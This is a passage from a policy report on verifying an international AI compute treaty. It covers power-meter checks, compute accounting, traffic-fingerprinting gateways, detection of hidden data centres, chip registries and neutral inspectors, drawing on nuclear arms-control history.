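The uncertainties are amounts of energy, and the overhead covers uses such as fans and idle power. From measurements on Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a power reading might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. Real hardware may be unable to reach this worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hides at least 41%.

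At full speed, the H100s in this hall could perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the same percentages held for them, an uncertainty of 41% would be about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above a 10^25 limit. The uncertainty falls to 5.9% if inspectors can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose several other restrictions. That would leave about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a 10^25 limit but above a 10^24 one. Even the lower figure assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm.

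### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "compute accounting" for checking that a known cluster has no large undeclared uses. The operator logs each job, including which chips it used and when, and gives the inspecting party cryptographic fingerprints of the code, data and results. The inspecting party then picks random pieces of these jobs. The operator sends the code and data for those pieces to a separate cluster that both sides trust, which reruns them and reports only whether the results match. Any chip time the operator cannot explain must be too short to carry out a violation.

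Here is an invented account for the hall over 100 days:

| Use | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Answering users' queries | 780,000 |
| Small permitted training runs | 120,000 |
| Switched off or under repair, confirmed by meters | 70,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **30,000** |
| Total | 1,000,000 |

A 10^25 FLOP run needs about 116,000 chip-days at full speed, so the 30,000 unexplained chip-days would not be enough. To finish the run, the operator would also have to lie about at least 86,000 of the 900,000 chip-days it declared as working time, or about 9.5%. By the sampling formula used for counting chips, re-running about 30 random, equal-sized pieces of the declared work would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. If each piece were an hour of work on one server, a trusted cluster of ten servers could re-run all 30 in about three hours.

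Under a 10^24 limit, the same account would fail before any sampling. A run of that size needs only about 11,600 chip-days at full speed, so the operator would have to explain all but 1.2% of its chip time.

The check also fails if inspectors compare only the results. If every declared job was real but took 10% less time than the operator claimed, every re-run would match, yet the operator would have 90,000 spare chip-days. Together with the unexplained 30,000, that is enough for the forbidden run. Inspectors therefore need to know how long each job should have taken on the operator's hardware. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run.

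Inspectors also have to add up the unexplained chip-days across all sites. Four halls could each pass inspection with 30,000 and together have enough for a 10^25 FLOP training run.

Re-running is more intrusive than reading a meter because the operator must hand over code and possibly model weights. Scher and Thiergart expect these to be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, so the trusted cluster would have to keep them from the inspecting party. No such cluster exists, and each side may suspect the other of tampering with the cluster's chips.

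### Fingerprinting the traffic

An operator could write a convincing log after the fact unless something recorded its work at the time. Network taps could do this by copying the data that passes through a cable. In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed a gateway that would process everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would work as follows:

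1. The gateway rewrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as unused padding and certain connection numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot send a code through their timing.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the contents and sends only that to the inspecting party. The operator has to store the contents.
3. A passive splitter diverts some of the light in the optical fibre to the operator, which can then check that nothing except fingerprints leaves for the inspecting party.
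4. Later, the inspecting party picks some fingerprints at random. The operator must produce the matching contents and send them to a secure facility, which re-runs the jobs that supposedly generated them.

The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the gateway needs, much as they would when choosing chips at random for inspection. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would give a 96% chance of catching an operator that had misreported 0.1% of its records. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, a year's records would fill about 1,260 petabytes under very wasteful assumptions. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, which the researchers estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

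A fingerprint can reveal the operator's secrets if it covers too little data. If a packet contained a single token, the inspecting party could fingerprint all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Fingerprinting 100 packets together prevents this, because there are too many combinations to try.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so a re-run has to allow for small differences, and an operator could use that allowance to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about one kilobit a day. Software that produces identical answers on every run could close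 most of the leak through answers, and Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such software for one of its models.

These figures are calculations, because nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues point to existing devices that process traffic at that speed, and expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

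The gateway is designed to keep the results of a forbidden training run from leaving the data centre unnoticed. Even a perfect gateway would not directly stop the run, so a state could still train a model there and use it on site. Taps on the cables between chips would address this by recording the training traffic, but Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of the taps to later work. A technician could also bypass the gateway by carrying the finished model out on a pocket-sized storage drive.

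### What could be installed now

Parts of each method already exist, but only shutdown is close to complete:

| Check | Usable now | Still to be developed | Work for cameras, guards and inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Breakers, seals and power meters | Agreed procedures | Look for hidden power supplies |
| Link limits | Slow cables between pods | Switches that inspectors can verify; limits that keep up with new training methods | Watch the cables and search for hidden radios |
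| Power readings | Probes and meters | Tests on real clusters; far fewer false alarms | Protect the probes and supervise reference recordings |
| Compute accounting | Job logs | A trusted cluster; reliable estimates of how long jobs should take | Confirm that the operator has declared every chip at the site |
| Network taps | Optical splitters and reprogrammable chips | A working gateway; exact re-runs | Keep data from leaving by any other route |

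Scher and Thiergart think link limits could be ready in less than two years. Unplugging the fast cables between pods would work sooner, though operators would have to reconnect them under supervision whenever they loaded a new model. Hidden radios are a serious concern because a link as fast as a 5G phone's, about 500 megabits per second, could be enough for distributed training. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

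The more sophisticated checks still require people on site. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an external power probe would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya combines network taps with re-runs and aims for equipment that states could install within weeks or months, but this system also relies on continuous guarding. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both the external devices and the security features inside chips until research has made substantial progress. Until then, a treaty could require operators either to switch their chips off or to run them in pods with slow links, and to accept closer inspection of any chips that need fast links.

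## How could chips that were never declared be found?

Every check described so far starts from a declared building. A state could pass all of them and still carry out a forbidden training run in a building it had not declared. Clean results are also poor evidence of the state's intentions, because a government with a secret site has no need to cheat at its declared ones.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

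Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and had to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors visited about twice a year and found the declared material, mostly fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, still there. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but it had never used this right to look for a secret site.

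The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country. Iraq had been using electromagnetic separation, a method from the American bomb project of the 1940s that most experts considered obsolete. The main plant, at Tarmiya, got the large amount of electricity it needed through buried cables. Western intelligence had not recognised what the plant was for.

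Governments then changed what the IAEA looks at. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, a state also declares its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, related research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces to check for traces of enriched uranium. The agency now assesses each state as a whole, comparing its declarations with trade records, satellite images, published research and information from other governments.

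An AI treaty could adopt most of this from the start, except the wipes, because chips leave no residue. Baker and colleagues suggest checking declared data centres against their designs, as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities, to make sure they have no hidden rooms. That would deal with secret work alongside declared work, as at Tuwaitha, but not with a separate plant like Tarmiya.

### What public research can account for

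In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used public data to estimate how much of the world's stock of frontier AI chips is already known. Of 20.2 million chips, researchers had placed 15% in identified facilities and traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to "other" owners.

All these figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public data on AI. Its ownership data measure computing power in H100-equivalents, so the 20.2 million is probably not a count of physical chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) gives a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents, which is consistent with this reading. The difference matters to an inspector because one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a million missing H100-equivalents could be only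 430,000 chips.

Most of the 4.5 million are probably not hidden. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, "China" covers purchases through official channels by companies in mainland China, with a separate estimate for smuggled chips. "Other" includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, firms that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. One of the cloud companies is CoreWeave, a well-known firm with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. Epoch AI could not attribute these purchases to named buyers using earnings reports, analysts' estimates and news stories. An inspectorate with the sellers' invoices could probably attribute many of them.

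However, knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch AI estimates ownership largely from sales revenue and does not say which country an owner's chips are in. If a company moved some of its chips to a secret building, its estimated total would stay the same.

This weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that the million or so chips nobody can trace to an owner are a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the known owners have hidden nothing, and a treaty inspectorate could not assume that of companies in a state it suspects.

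The 15% figure is also out of date. It appears to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 46% on 3 December. Coverage tripled in about a year because researchers looked at more places, so a low percentage mainly reflects how much they have searched.

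The 46% has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. For a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that range spans 9.9 million, about 340 times the number needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. Public research on this scale can help governments decide where to look, but it is much too imprecise to rule out a violation.

### What satellites can and cannot see

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres from above by the cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It then estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, for example, it estimated about 210 megawatts from seven cooling towers with two large fans each, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Where it could compare its cooling estimates with another source, they were between 77% and 118% of the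 other figure.

This also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has chips with the computing power of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI judged that one building was operating, partly because its cooling fans left coloured smears in a satellite image. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving objects appear smeared.

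Nobody was hiding these sites, though. Epoch AI usually starts with a company announcement, news story or social media post, then uses satellite images to find the exact place. It found Amazon data centres in Mississippi after a newspaper mentioned them. There would be no such lead for a secret site, so somebody would have to search whole regions.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. They reason that a site of this size needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and ordinary air-conditioning units are enough for 100.

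The 10-megawatt figure is based on one image classifier, made by Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are not much evidence, because a classifier that could find half of the smaller sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

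The figure may also be too optimistic about large sites. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips get hotter, but a state that wanted secrecy could accept the extra cost or spread the chips out.

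The following table compares the 10-megawatt limit with the size of a violation. It uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt per H100, including other equipment, and Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3 kilowatts:

| Forbidden run in 100 days | H100s needed | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3–0.4 MW | Very unlikely |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3–4 MW | Doubtful |
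| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29–38 MW | Probably, if it is one site and nobody disguises it |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290–380 MW | Very likely, unless divided among many sites |

A violator could keep a 10^26 run below the limit by splitting it among three or four sites, or by using one 10,000-chip site for about 290 days. Less efficient chips would make the run harder to hide because they use more power. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a 10^26 run on its hardware would need about 61 megawatts.

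### Electricity and disguised buildings

A data centre uses power steadily day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. An electricity company could search its records for steady loads, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills, cold stores and 137 American cryptocurrency mines have them too. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the lower threshold, millions of ordinary businesses could have similar loads.

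The search depends on the electricity company's cooperation, and a state that is cheating may own the company. The operator could also generate its own power. Gas deliveries or a new pipeline might then reveal the site, but only if inspectors thought to look for them.

Power records and satellite images are still useful together because they fail for different reasons. A building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a small smelter is worth inspecting. Chips hidden in a real smelter would be harder to detect, since an extra 10 megawatts might be within its normal variation and it already has cooling equipment.

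*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s hidden in sealed capsules on the seabed. Power and cooling looked manageable. Repairs were the main problem, because technicians constantly have to replace parts and reseat cables in a large cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour.

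Once the capsules were running, they would be hard to find. The sea would usually dilute their heat too much for a satellite to detect, and a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of them, probably inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Their construction would be easier to spot. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and Teague and colleagues estimate that perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables. Governments can track these ships by satellite, but this would not help if the state laid its cable before anyone started watching, or as part of a normal commercial project.

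Teague and colleagues conclude that a disguised industrial building or a disused mine would be easier for the violator than an underwater site, because trucks can deliver the servers and staff can repair them. This seems right for 100,000 chips. An underwater site seems less far-fetched for a 10^24 FLOP run, though a rented warehouse would still be simpler. At the rate of interruptions in Llama's training, 290 chips would have only about one a week, and they could fit in a single capsule of the size one company advertises.

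Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from the fans and compressors of a data center hidden underground, such as in a mine, but they have to be close to it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect them to confirm a suspicion rather than raise one, and note that an operator could dampen the vibrations. Intercepting communications also has limits, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, and a state could disconnect the cluster from outside networks altogether.

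### Purchase records and people

Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a hidden data centre. A furniture warehouse that buys 10 megawatts of cooling equipment and switchgear would look suspicious. Checking these records works best when the supplier is in another country. A state that makes its own equipment could order it through the army, or buy extra for a declared site and send some of it to a hidden one.

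Human sources can reveal sites that look ordinary from outside. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective, and note strong precedents for both. The chance of a report depends on how many people know. If 200 people know about a secret site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%, so a small site, which needs fewer staff, would be harder to discover this way. The 1% is an invented figure, and a state that threatens employees' families could make the real one much smaller.

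Iraq shows both the value and the danger of such sources. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Within weeks Iraq gave inspectors a large collection of documents it had hidden during four years of inspections. Another defector, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his claim to argue for war in 2003, and he later admitted he had made it up.

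A treaty should treat a tip as a reason to visit a site, not as proof of a violation. Inspectors could also interview people who have not come forward, such as former employees of chip distributors or engineers who suddenly left a known AI laboratory. The interviews would have to be private, preferably held abroad, and offered to enough people that accepting one would not mark anyone as an informer.

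Combining sources matters most when visits are scarce. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow 20 challenge inspections of each party a year. Suppose three secret sites are among 1,000 buildings with a suitable power load. Twenty random visits would have a 6% chance of finding at least one. If purchase records and tips reduced the list to 50 buildings and all three sites were still on it, the chance would rise to 79%. But a well-disguised site might drop off the list, and visits to the listed buildings would then never find it.

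### Would detection fail first?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the limit on training falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before tracking or monitoring does. A registry can track every chip individually however low the limit is, but smaller hidden sites are harder to distinguish from other buildings, and more buildings resemble them.

The second half of this argument has reasonable support that does not depend on Clymer's classifier. Small data centres use common cooling equipment, and far more buildings have a 100-kilowatt load than a 10-megawatt one.

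The first half is mostly judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten "expect" that inspectors, cameras and other monitoring would be technically sufficient, with a complete shutdown if doubts remain. For new chips, the equivalent fallback is to stop production. They have not tested either regime, and they do not discuss how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement. If operators refused to switch off their chips, monitoring could also fail under a low limit. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip hall, just over 1% of chip time left unexplained would be enough for a 10^24 run.

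Their ordering is therefore plausible for a treaty that can order shutdowns, but less certain for one that keeps most chips running. They also say they did not investigate deliberate concealment in depth. They cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, partly because secret data centres are hard to find. But chips sold before the tracking starts would still have to be added to the list another way.

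### Making the first list

The first list could combine states' reports with the sales records that Scher and colleagues want national authorities to collect. The sales records should come first, so that states know when they declare their chips that inspectors can check the declarations. Each record should give the chip's serial number and first buyer. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so much of the work would involve a few large sets of accounts. Companies that make chips for their own use would also have to report them. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out chips designed by Meta and Microsoft.

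States would then declare what they hold, and inspectors would compare the two lists. The result might look like this invented balance for the whole world:

| Invented opening balance | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold, according to makers' records | 20,000,000 |
| Declared by states and confirmed by inspectors | 19,200,000 |
| Failed or scrapped, with evidence | 250,000 |
| Reported under an amnesty | 150,000 |
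| **Unexplained** | **400,000** |

If these chips were H100s, a 2% gap would be enough for about 14 separate runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Serial numbers would make the gap easier to investigate than a statistical estimate would, because inspectors would have 400,000 specific chips to look for and would know the first buyer of each. They could start with the buyers linked to thousands of these chips.

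The amnesty is for owners who have a reason to hide their chips but are not planning a forbidden training run. A company that bought smuggled servers would risk prosecution by declaring them, so it would probably keep quiet. A treaty could grant it immunity if it reported the chips within, say, 90 days and moved them to a monitored site. The treaty could also provide for buying the chips. At about $50,000 each, 29,000 chips would cost $1.45 billion, which is small compared with what AI companies spend on data centres.

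A state that hid chips deliberately would ignore the amnesty, but it would still help inspectors by removing many ordinary smugglers and careless owners from the list of suspects. The amnesty should happen only once, since owners who expect another will wait for it. The United States might object to forgiving people who broke its export controls, and it would have to decide whether a more complete record of chips justified forgiving them.

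After the deadline, inspectors would use challenge visits to resolve the remaining contradictions. Similar efforts in nuclear inspections have had varied results. In one case, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and gave the IAEA extensive access and old operating records. After it disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, the agency spent months checking the programme's history and found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete.

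In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so more than once. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had caught a false declaration but had not learned how much plutonium was missing. Chip inspectors could be in the same position if they found servers with missing chips and the owner would not say where the chips had gone.

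### What happens as the chips get older

If the registry captured all new production, nobody could add new chips to the hidden stock without diverting them from a recorded location. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect a search for hidden chips to be needed only when a state joins the agreement. Chips already hidden would gradually fail, but at the 0.45% annual replacement rate used earlier, about 28,350 of 29,000 hidden H100s would still work after five years. Even at 5% a year, about 22,400 would. An operator with no legal source of spares could take parts from broken servers.

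Old chips also become less useful compared with new ones, which would help if governments worried only about a rival keeping up with the most advanced models. Preventing a particular dangerous capability would be harder, because the improvement in algorithms described earlier would reduce the computing power needed to reach it. A hidden cluster that was too small to matter when the treaty began could become sufficient within a few years, even if no chips were added.

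Evidence about the old stock would also change over time. More people might talk. If a secret site had a 10% chance of being discovered each year, it would have a 41% chance of being found within five years. But distributors go out of business, companies delete old invoices and witnesses forget details. Inspectors should therefore copy the sales records as early as possible, ideally before the treaty takes effect.

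Scrapping old chips also creates new gaps in the records. If owners scrapped two million chips a year and 1% lacked proof of destruction, another 20,000 chips would be unaccounted for every year. Most would probably be in landfill, but inspectors could not tell from the records which ones somebody had kept.

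## Could neutral states supply the inspectors?

A government accused of hiding chips will probably question the inspectors as well as their evidence. China and the United States could each dismiss the other's inspectors as spies. Inspectors from Switzerland or Singapore might be harder to dismiss, because neither country is racing to build the most powerful AI. No government or research group appears to have published a detailed plan for neutral inspection of AI data centres, so the best evidence comes from arms control, including one case in which officers from officially neutral states inspected two hostile armies.

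### Four ways to choose inspectors

| Arrangement | Who will most readily believe the findings | Main weakness | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals inspect each other | The two rival governments | Inspectors may also spy | START I and the INF Treaty |
| An international body inspects | Other members of the treaty | Members bargain over staff, and may infiltrate the body | The IAEA |
| Neutral states send teams | Governments outside the rivalry | Each rival must act on a report by foreigners | None for AI; Korea in the 1950s comes closest |
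| Mixed teams work together | Both rivals, if the team agrees | Deadlock if it does not | The Argentine–Brazilian nuclear agency |

Under START, American officers counted Russian missiles and reported to Washington, which had no reason to doubt them. If a Swiss team inspected Chinese data centers instead, American officials would have to trust the team's skill and its ability to resist Chinese pressure. But a host country may show a neutral team more than it would show a rival.

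Neutral inspectors are worth having only if the extra access they get outweighs the doubts about their reports. Suppose that a team with full access exposes a violation 80% of the time. If the host lets rival inspectors into only half of its halls, the chance falls to 40%. If it opens every hall to neutral inspectors but the other government acts on only 60% of their adverse reports, the chance that a violation is both exposed and acted on is 48%. These figures are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the result.

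An international body has a different advantage when many states join. If 20 states all inspected one another, they would need 380 inspecting relationships, but a central body would need only 20. States can still use such a body to spy. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, have shared an inspection agency since 1991. Its inspectors from each country check plants in the other, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues similarly combines an international technical body with American and Chinese inspectors.

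### Who inspected under past treaties

At a research event in April 2026, two teams used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to see whom past treaties had chosen as inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, an average of three per treaty.

The database codes each mechanism by who inspects. The treaty's parties may inspect each other, the treaty may create a body to do it, or the parties may delegate the work to an existing organisation. The teams then compared treaties between two parties with treaties between more than two. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, give the breakdown behind the percentages, from which the counts below follow:

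| Type of treaty | Mechanisms | Parties inspect | Institutions inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 61 | 58 (95%) | 3 (5%) |
| Multilateral | 38 | 20 (53%) | 18 (47.4%), of which 10 through a new body and 8 through an existing one |

The two teams disagree about the number of treaties (Chennery and colleagues count 31), and neither explains how it decided what counts as a separate mechanism. A few American–Soviet treaties with many provisions could therefore account for much of the 95%.

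These figures count the mechanisms negotiators wrote into treaties, regardless of how well they worked. A mechanism counts even if it never caught a violation or, like challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention up to 2020, was never used. The countries also chose their own arrangements. Two superpowers with large militaries and intelligence services had the resources to inspect each other, but a small state in a treaty with a hundred members lacked the resources to inspect the rest. The higher rate of mutual inspection in bilateral treaties is therefore no evidence that it detects more violations.

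The database also has little information about neutral states, because its three categories do not include them. A team of Swiss officers would have to go under one of the institutional headings. The data start six years after the Korean armistice, the most relevant case.

Chennery and colleagues found that institutions ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections. Such inspections made up 43% of all institutional mechanisms, but only about 5% of those in which the parties inspect each other. They take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when states are adversaries. However, most challenge inspections and most institutions appear in multilateral treaties, so the number of parties may explain both.

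Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties inspecting each other do. This fits the earlier estimates for cameras, because somebody has to review the images and repair the equipment every week, and a permanent staff can do that more easily than visiting delegations can.

Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of AI companies and prepare an international inspectorate for later, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation for a multilateral treaty, with continuous monitoring backed by visits. They would also let anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, because states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. An automatic trigger would suit neutral inspectors, who would not have to decide whether to accuse the United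 States or China. But it would have to produce far fewer false alarms than the power monitors tested so far.

### Neutral inspectors in Korea

The July 1953 armistice stopped the fighting in Korea and barred both sides from bringing in more troops or weapons. They could replace worn-out weapons with the same number of similar ones, but only through five named ports of entry on each side. This resembles a rule that lets a data centre replace failed chips but not add any.

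A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission monitored these limits. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, so two communist governments allied with the Soviet Union qualified. The commission had 20 inspection teams, ten stationed at the ports and ten held ready to investigate elsewhere. Half of each team's officers came from Sweden and Switzerland, and half from Poland and Czechoslovakia.

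The United Nations Command soon complained that the North was bringing in aircraft and weapons by other routes, and that the Polish and Czechoslovak officers blocked investigations. With two members from each camp, the commission had no majority to overrule them. South Koreans demonstrated against the communist officers, whom they regarded as spies. By early 1955 Sweden and Switzerland wanted to reduce or end the commission's work.

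In 1956 the United Nations Command suspended inspections in the South, and the teams withdrew from the ports on both sides. A year later the Command announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the limits on new weapons, citing violations by the North. American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in 1958. Swiss and Swedish officers are still at the border, but they no longer inspect ports.

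Port inspections had the same gap in coverage that a chip registry has, because inspectors could count what passed through the declared ports but not what went around them. The voting problem was avoidable. It arose because each side had chosen its own neutrals, so the commission divided along the same lines as the conflict it was supposed to be neutral in. An AI treaty could instead have both sides start from one list of, say, ten states and let each strike out four. This would leave at least two states that neither side had rejected.

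### Norway and the mock warhead

Neutral inspectors also need to check secret equipment without learning how it works. Britain and Norway began studying this problem for nuclear warheads in 2007. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping countries without nuclear weapons acquire them, so British officials could not simply show Norwegian inspectors a warhead.

In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon, and the British played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The inspectors used seals, cameras and radiation measurements to track a mock weapon containing a radioactive cobalt source through the dismantling process, while the hosts controlled what they could see. In a second exercise in 2010, Norwegians inspected a site in Britain.

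The two countries also built an "information barrier", a device that measures radiation from a closed container but shows only a green or red light. Inspectors learn whether the object meets an agreed test without seeing the measurement. The trusted cluster for re-running AI jobs would work on the same principle.

However, the inspectors needed to know that the device's readings were accurate, and the hosts needed to know that it was not recording secrets. Designing it together and keeping it simple helped, but did not settle how inspectors could trust it after the hosts had held it. A cluster running modern AI software is far more complicated than a radiation detector. Britain and Norway are also NATO allies, so the exercises did not test the procedures between hostile states. They suggest that inspectors from a country without frontier AI could do useful work, but they do not show that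 China would accept Norwegian inspectors.

### The right to refuse an inspector

Existing treaties let governments object to individual inspectors. The IAEA must ask a state to accept each proposed inspector. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector, but it cannot remove accepted inspectors from a team once it has received notice of the inspection.

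A country can weaken an inspectorate without ending it by refusing some of its inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Iraq went further in 1997 and expelled the Americans on the United Nations inspection teams. The United Nations withdrew nearly all the other inspectors in response, and the teams, including the Americans, returned about a week later.

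An AI treaty could limit each party to rejecting, for example, 10% of the roster a year without giving reasons. It should also require parties to accept or reject inspectors before any are assigned to a site, so that a state can't delay a visit by objecting to one person at a time. Governments would reject inspectors from neutral states less often, but they could still object to one who had worked for an American AI company or studied at a Chinese military university.

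### Jobs other than inspecting

A neutral state may be more useful in a role that needs less trust, and keeping the registry is probably the easiest such role. If states keep their own entries and deposit only fingerprints, as described earlier, the keeper cannot tell from the registry where the chips are. Its main job is to prevent anyone from replacing an old fingerprint. Two neutral states could hold separate copies, so that a violator would have to corrupt both.

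Hosting the facility that re-runs AI jobs would be harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a "mutually verified data center" that could compute on sensitive material without exposing it, along with simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres. It suggests that the scheme could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. In a neutral country, neither rival's police could seize the machines, and the treaty could protect the building like an embassy. But American companies might have to send code and model weights abroad, where a spy from any country could try to steal them.

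Choosing the chips would also be difficult, because China might distrust Nvidia hardware and the United States might distrust Huawei's. The facility could run each job on both, but the results would probably differ more than those from identical chips. The facility would then have to allow for larger rounding differences, which would make small lies easier to hide.

Switzerland already hosts sensitive tests, but its neutrality has not protected the laboratory that runs them from political attack or espionage. The Spiez Laboratory analyses samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which normally sends each set to at least two laboratories in different countries. In 2018 the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used in the English city of Salisbury. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then claimed that Spiez had found a different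 chemical. The OPCW explained that this chemical came from a control sample it had added to test the laboratories. Dutch authorities later said that four Russian intelligence officers they had expelled had planned to travel on to Spiez.

Neutral states could also help settle disputed findings. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up in The Hague in 1981, has nine members: three appointed by each government and three from third countries. It has awarded more than $2 billion to American claimants, despite long hostility between the two governments. But it has taken decades to work through its cases, while a panel judging a possible 100-day training run would have to decide within days. The panel might order the suspected chips switched off before it judges the evidence.

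### The lesson of Crypto AG

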